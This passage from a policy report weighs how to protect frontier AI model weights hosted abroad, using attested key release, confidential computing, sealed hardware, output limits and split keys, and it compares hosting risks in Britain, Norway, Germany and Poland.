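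The rule needs careful wording because developers also run models to do research, as Brookings points out. This research may involve unreleased models even when nobody is training one. A rule that banned only training abroad would let those models leave the country.

### Releasing keys only to verified hardware

For models that do go abroad, a developer can keep control of the encryption key. With a server in Oslo, the process would work roughly like this:

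1. The developer encrypts the weights in California and sends the encrypted file to Oslo.
2. When the server starts, its chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is about to run, and signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's computer in California checks that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches approved software.
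4. If both checks succeed, California sends the key in a form that only that chip can unlock.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions. After a restart, it has to ask for the key again.

According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), RAND's 2024 report recommended decrypting weights only inside a verified environment. If Norway then ordered the data centre's owner to hand over the weights, it would get only an encrypted file. The developer could prepare for a political break by making the software request a new key every day. A ministry could still serve an order on the developer, so no employee in Norway should be able to release a key.

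The process also relies on the chip's manufacturer to protect its signing secrets. Anyone who obtained them could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine chip and request the key from California.

Confidential computing protects the weights in the last step, when the server decrypts them for use. Researchers with physical access to machines have defeated some of these protections, and a host state can obtain that access. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important priorities in AI security, but also that it was not designed to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. It therefore makes theft considerably harder for a data centre's staff, but probably less so for a well-equipped intelligence service.

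### Hardware that never releases the weights

Gekker and colleagues also describe a proposed "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and run the model. It would accept questions and return answers, but would have no function for exporting the weights. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100 chips, so a module built with current chips would have to enclose much of a server rack, or link several sealed units securely.

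*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two other ways to tie a model to its hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint, so the weights work properly only on one particular chip. The other builds the weights permanently into the silicon, which would be expensive for a developer that replaces its models every few months.

These designs prevent copying better than they prevent use. If Norwegian police seized a sealed module, they might be unable to extract the weights but could still ask the model questions. To prevent that, the module would have to stop running unless the developer regularly renewed its permission.

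### Limiting outgoing traffic

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets requirements for "weight enclaves", isolated networks that contain the weights and any systems needing direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single building and may not connect directly to another. Each also has a limit on outgoing data, and anything over the limit must leave on encrypted physical media.

A popular service needs a fairly high limit. Suppose 10,000 people are receiving answers at once, each at 50 tokens (pieces of words) a second, with 4 bytes per token:

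10,000 × 50 × 4 × 8 = 16 million bits per second

At that speed, a thief could send out the one-terabyte model in less than six days. The enclave therefore also needs a filter that lets through only ordinary answers, and a separate limit for each customer. A thief might still hide pieces of the weights in text that looks like ordinary answers, but this would be slower and easier to notice.

### Splitting a key between states

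A developer can also divide a key so that several governments or companies have to agree before anyone can use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line:

y = 7 + 3x

The party splitting the key gives Britain the line's value at x = 1, which is 10, gives Norway the value at x = 2, which is 13, and keeps the value at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and the key is the line's value at x = 0. One point is not enough, because many lines pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key.

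In this example, Britain and Norway could recover the key without the developer. The developer could keep a veto by requiring its own share every time.

The number of shares required affects both theft and reliability. Suppose each holder has an independent 5% chance in a year of wrongly giving up its share. If any two of three shares are enough, the chance that a thief gets the key is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007, or 0.7%

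If the system requires all three, the chance falls to about 0.01%, but any one holder can then stop the service. If each has a 5% chance of refusing to cooperate, the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − 0.95³ = 0.14, or 14%

Splitting the key protects it only until a machine puts it back together. A thief can then attack that machine, so split keys work best with verified hardware.

### Which routes the measures close

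| Measure | Negotiated access | Compelled access | Government-held copy | Covert access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased models and training at home | Open to remote testing | Closed at foreign sites for those models; open for models served abroad | Closed unless the developer makes an exception | Partly closed: the host loses its local advantage, but remote hacking remains |
| Keys released only to verified hardware | Open on the developer's terms | Closed through the operator, open through the developer | Partly closed: the developer can withhold the next key | Partly closed: stolen disks hold only encrypted data |
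| Confidential computing | Open to use | Partly closed: ordinary staff can't read the weights, but the state may attack the chips | Partly closed, for the same reason | Partly closed, for the same reason |
| Dedicated weight hardware | Open to use, closed to copying | Closed to copying if the device holds; open to use after seizure | Closed to copying if the device holds; open to use | Closed to copying if the device holds; open to stolen logins |
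| Limits on outgoing data | Open to use | Open: officers can enter the building | Open: the government controls the network | Closed to fast copying over the network, open to stolen drives and logins |
| Split keys | Open if enough holders agree | Closed through one holder, open once a machine has the key | Partly closed: one government can't unlock the copy alone | Closed through one holder, open once a machine has the key |

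No measure closes negotiated access completely, since a developer can always agree to hand over the weights.

### Shared custody and allied partnerships

Some proposals would give allies a share in developing the model. Belfield suggests a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, modelled partly on the F-35 programme. Allies would contribute money, chips, energy and staff, and Washington would consult them but make the final decisions. The main clusters would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would protect them.

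Belfield suggests that allies could use the finished model through an API, or that the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies and public agencies in each country. He compares sending out weights to shipping enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, but copying a file leaves the original intact, so API access would be easier to police.

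Belfield ranks a purely American project as the most secure, followed by an allied project and then a private one. He still prefers to include allies, for reasons other than security, such as sharing costs and making the project more legitimate. He also warns that excluded allies could pool their resources without the United States, though he considers this a second-best option for them.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) advocate something much like this in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo published by Oxford's AI governance institute. The partnership would consist of "bridge powers", countries with plenty of talent and some computing power, but not enough to keep up at the frontier alone. They estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Members would pool their resources in a few core facilities.

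The partnership would avoid renting computers in non-member countries, partly because the provider could manipulate the model or cut off access. If the United States were outside the partnership, the members would list it as a threat. Abecassis and colleagues say this assessment could change if better hardware security made it harder for a provider to exploit its physical access.

The blueprint leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, so it does not settle who would hold the weights. If a core facility were in France, the other members would have the same concerns about French warrants that an American developer has now. Splitting the keys among members would help, as long as no government could unlock the model alone.

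In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make the case for such a partnership from Sweden's perspective. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave organisations including NATO and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) access to Mythos 5, but the American order cut them off ten days later. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that getting access back does not solve Sweden's problem, because it gives Sweden no say in how developers train and control their models.

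They suggest that Sweden could contribute low-carbon power and researchers, and that partners could train one model across data centres in several countries. They acknowledge that Europe has about a tenth of America's operational AI computing capacity, that nobody has yet demonstrated the newer methods at the scale of the largest models, and that a partnership would not automatically put safety first.

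Training across borders also conflicts with the advice to keep weights in a single building. In some common methods, each site holds a full copy of the weights and periodically shares its updates with the others. Training at sites in five countries would therefore put full copies under five legal systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats its own limits on geographically distributed training as an open question.

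If the partnership succeeded, its members would have less reason to steal American weights. They might also get more help from the US government, as Britain did under the 1958 nuclear agreement after building its own bomb.

### One released model in four countries

Suppose an American developer wants to serve the same released model from a commercial data centre in Britain, Norway, Germany or Poland, and an American cloud company owns all four sites. All four countries belong to NATO. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked list Norway, Germany and Poland among the NSA's third-party partners.

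Whatever the country, the developer would keep the keys in California, use confidential computing on dedicated machines, and limit outgoing data. The last column lists what the developer should add to these measures.

| Host | Intelligence ties to the US | 2025 export status | Route of greatest concern | Conditions to add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Five Eyes member | On the list | Compelled access through the operator, which may be unable to disclose a warrant | No British employee or subsidiary can release a key |
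| Norway | NSA third-party partner | On the list | Covert access, possibly on behalf of another service | Checks on who can reach the site and its cables |
| Germany | NSA third-party partner | On the list | Covert access, given the BND's past targeting of allies | Staff vetting that also covers links to German intelligence |
| Poland | NSA third-party partner | Not on the list | Covert access, given recent use of spyware at home | Short-lived keys and a review after each change of government |

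The entries for Norway and Germany rest on thin evidence. Norway's is based mainly on an analogy with Denmark's reported help to the NSA, and Germany's BND mostly wanted information about third countries. The evidence for Poland is more recent. In 2024 its new government disclosed that the country's services had used Pegasus spyware against nearly 600 people between 2017 and 2022. The known targets included opposition politicians. RAND warned about host governments that use state power on their own soil, but Pegasus infects phones, and its use doesn't prove an interest in model weights.

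Export status makes no difference here, because the 2025 exception went by the recipient's headquarters and the cloud company is American.

Good protection may matter more than the choice of country. Suppose British authorities have a 1% chance of trying to take the weights in a given year and Polish authorities a 3% chance. Either would succeed 50% of the time without protection and 5% of the time with it. The yearly chance of losing the weights to Polish authorities with protection would then be 0.15%, lower than the 0.5% chance of losing them to British authorities without it.

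| Site | Yearly chance of theft by the host |
| --- | --- |
| Britain, without the measures | 0.5% |
| Poland, with the measures | 0.15% |
| Britain, with the measures | 0.05% |

On these invented numbers, a protected site in Warsaw is safer than an unprotected one in London. But if a state can defeat the hardware and the measures lower its chance of success only from 50% to 40%, the protected Warsaw site carries a 1.2% risk and the unprotected London site is safer. The case for deciding by kind of access therefore depends heavily on whether the hardware can withstand the host state. Until independent tests show that it can, a developer has good reason to consider the country as well.

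### The same countries with an unreleased model

A developer gains little by running an unreleased model in London or Warsaw, because the model has no customers there. The developer also has more to lose if the model is stolen before release. AISI found that open models lag by four to seven months, so a thief who took a model three months before its release would have a lead of seven to ten months over them.

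| | Released model | Unreleased model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to host it abroad | Nearby users and extra capacity | Extra capacity only |
| Typical work | Answering questions with fixed weights | Training, fine-tuning and studying the model's internals |
| Who needs direct access to the weights | Almost nobody | Many researchers and engineers |
| Weights in any of the four countries | Yes, with the conditions above | No, unless the developer can't find enough capacity at home |
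| Testing by an allied government | Through an API | Through the developer's own servers, with named testers |

Sealed hardware suits a finished model, but researchers developing a new one need to change and inspect its weights. A foreign research site would also have earlier versions of the model, training code and staff who knew the developer's methods, so an intruder could take much more than one set of weights.

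The answer on weights is therefore the same for all four countries, with no exception for Britain as a Five Eyes member. Britain still has an advantage in testing, because AISI has experience with unreleased models. The developer could let named AISI staff use the model on its servers in California, perhaps after a short delay while American agencies fix the most urgent flaws. A German or Polish agency could get the same terms if it had suitable staff and agreed to restrict what it passed on.

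The exception for capacity is the hardest case. If the developer could not get enough electricity in the United States, it might consider training in Norway. It would then need a whole training site that could withstand the Norwegian state, which is much harder to build than a sealed server for a finished model. A treaty in which Norway promised not to seize or copy the weights would help, but the security of the developer's most valuable models would then depend on Norway keeping its promise.
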